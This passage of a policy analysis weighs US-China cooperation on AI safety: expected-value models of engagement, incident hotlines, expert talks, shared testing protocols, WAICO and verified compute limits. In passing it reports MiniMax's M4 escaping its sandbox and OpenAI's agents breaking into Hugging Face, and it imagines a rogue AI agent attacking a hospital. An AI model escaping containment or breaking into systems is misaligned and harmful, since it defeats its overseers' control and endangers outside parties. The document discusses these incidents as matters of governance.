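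Motives matter when they change how likely a partner is to comply. Suppose a partner that wants safety has a 60% chance of complying and one that wants only influence has a 20% chance.

| Partner's motive | Expected value without verification | Expected value with verification |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | +3.4 | +4.6 |
| Influence only | −2.2 | +0.2 |

Without verification, the government has to judge the partner's motive correctly before deciding whether to engage. If verification is available, engagement is worthwhile with either kind of partner, although only barely with the one that wants influence.

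The result depends heavily on how much harm comes from giving China legitimacy. If that harm is set at 3 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 50% without verification and 36% with it, so verification only returns the threshold to its original level. A critic who thinks recognition is China's main aim can therefore accept the formula and still reject the deal. Much of the harm may also fall on people outside the negotiations, such as journalists in a country that adopts Chinese rules on online content, and a government that counts only its own losses will underestimate it.

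The model assumes that refusing does no harm. If refusing would leave a dangerous race unchecked, a harm of 2, the threshold without verification falls from 36% to 21%. The model also leaves out two effects of verification. The partner is more likely to comply if it expects cheating to be caught, which makes verification more useful than the model implies, but inspections can reveal secrets, which makes it less useful.

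The model also has only two outcomes, success and betrayal, but a partner that wants prestige may simply sign a declaration and lose interest. If the only alternative to success is an empty declaration, engagement is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 10%. Empty declarations are therefore less dangerous than broken promises, but a government that signs many of them incurs the legitimacy penalty each time. Finally, the model describes a single decision, whereas governments can start small and learn from how the partner behaves.

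### Which kinds of engagement depend on motive

The value of engagement depends less on China's motives when China would gain little by cheating, when others could detect the cheating, and when others give up little in advance. The table starts with the forms of engagement that depend least on motive. The third column gives a signal to ask for, which China would probably refuse to give if it had no real interest in safety or shared control.

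| Engagement | Dependence on motive | What to ask of China | What China could fairly ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | Low | A prompt report of a serious failure at a Chinese laboratory before outsiders discover it | Equally prompt American reports, and a promise not to base sanctions on Chinese ones |
| Expert talks | Low | Permission for Chinese experts to share and publish unflattering test results | Visas for its scientists and an equal say over the agenda |
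| Shared testing methods | Medium | An order requiring Chinese laboratories to run the agreed tests before release | The same tests for American models, and a part in writing them |
| Joining WAICO | High | Equal votes, a published budget and a secretariat head from another country | Financial contributions from members, and no American penalties for joining |
| Binding limits | Very high without inspections | Inspectors at its largest AI data centres | Inspections of American ones, and relief from some chip controls |

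**Incident hotlines.** According to EconoTimes, Bessent wants the US and China to be able to warn each other quickly when something goes badly wrong with one of their models. China would have a selfish reason to send such a warning. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese company and attacked an American hospital, Beijing would want Washington to know that it was an accident. The main risk would be that a government describes a deliberate attack as an accident, so a warning should include technical evidence that the other side can check.

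Bucknall and colleagues recommend agreeing on what counts as an AI incident and who must tell whom about it. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), published by the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, argues for regular contact before anything goes wrong. The two governments could practise with incidents that are already public. China could explain how MiniMax's M4 escaped from its sandbox, and the United States could explain how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This would be good practice, but it would not demonstrate good faith, because the companies' embarrassment is already public and neither government would be giving up much.

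Scientists in expert talks can learn from a sound experiment regardless of what their governments want. Bucknall and colleagues note that American and Chinese researchers already collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries. The risk of leaks is small if participants discuss published methods, and a government that finds the talks useless can stop attending.

The choice of participants matters more. In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment found that the association's main function was to represent China in international discussions. An organization with that role could easily limit itself to statements, so foreign institutes should ask it to bring data. Participants in a Brookings discussion of the summer's AI summits generally agreed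 that AI needs independent evaluators beyond the safety institutes. Such evaluators could also join the talks.

Governments can share a method for testing AI systems without sharing everything they learn from it. In the early 1960s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and Americans were safer if Soviet officers could not launch a weapon without permission.

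For similar reasons, Bucknall and colleagues consider common protocols easier than joint evaluations. Two laboratories can agree on how long testers should try to break a model's safeguards and how to report the results. A joint test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon would be much riskier, because the questions may contain dangerous knowledge. Motive matters more for common protocols than for a hotline, because a company can run an agreed test carelessly or publish only the results it likes. If China made the tests compulsory at home, it would accept delays for its own companies, which a government interested only in appearances would try to avoid.

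China gains recognition as soon as a government signs up to WAICO, while the new member's benefits depend on what China and the secretariat do later. China has also promised little that is specific, so a member has no obvious way to detect a breach. A government that joins is therefore relying on China's intentions, or at least on China's wish to keep its members happy.

Governments that have not joined still have some bargaining power. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that the organization is still settling its leadership and governance. A large developing country could insist on equal votes and a public budget before signing. It would win far fewer concessions if it waited until the rules were fixed.

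Southeast Asian countries are more cautious. Turobov describes how their regional organization, ASEAN, engages with China's 2023 initiative while working with the United States on standards and with India on practical skills. He calls this "acknowledgement without endorsement, participation without adoption". A government could treat WAICO the same way by sending officials to its courses without signing its political statements, if the organization allows this. But if the State Department carries out its threat, US partners that join WAICO could lose access to the US-led coalition, whatever China's motives are.

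A binding limit on the most capable models would bring the largest benefit if it worked and the largest loss if China cheated. If the loss from betrayal in the earlier example were 8 instead of 4, a government would need a 50% chance of compliance. China would also be tempted to cheat, because a secret model could bring a large military or commercial advantage.

Neither government is close to such an agreement. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed global rules while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China would probably want chips in return for accepting limits, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts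 already see new American curbs on AI chips as a test of the détente. China could reasonably ask for relief from those curbs if it accepted inspections. Without inspections, the extra chips could help China build the models the agreement was meant to prevent.

The two governments could first find out whether inspections would work. Bucknall and colleagues consider verification research one of the more suitable subjects for cooperation between rivals, partly because measuring how much computing power a company used to train a model does not make the model more capable. In an AI version of the 1988 experiment, American scientists might measure a training run in a Chinese data centre, and Chinese scientists might measure one in an American data centre. Each side would tell a neutral third party in advance how much computing it would use, and the visitors would try to work out the amount with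 instruments that both governments had examined. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws, so that neither side could easily hide a flaw. The visitors might still learn something about the building's chips and security, so both governments would probably choose an ordinary commercial site for the first attempt.
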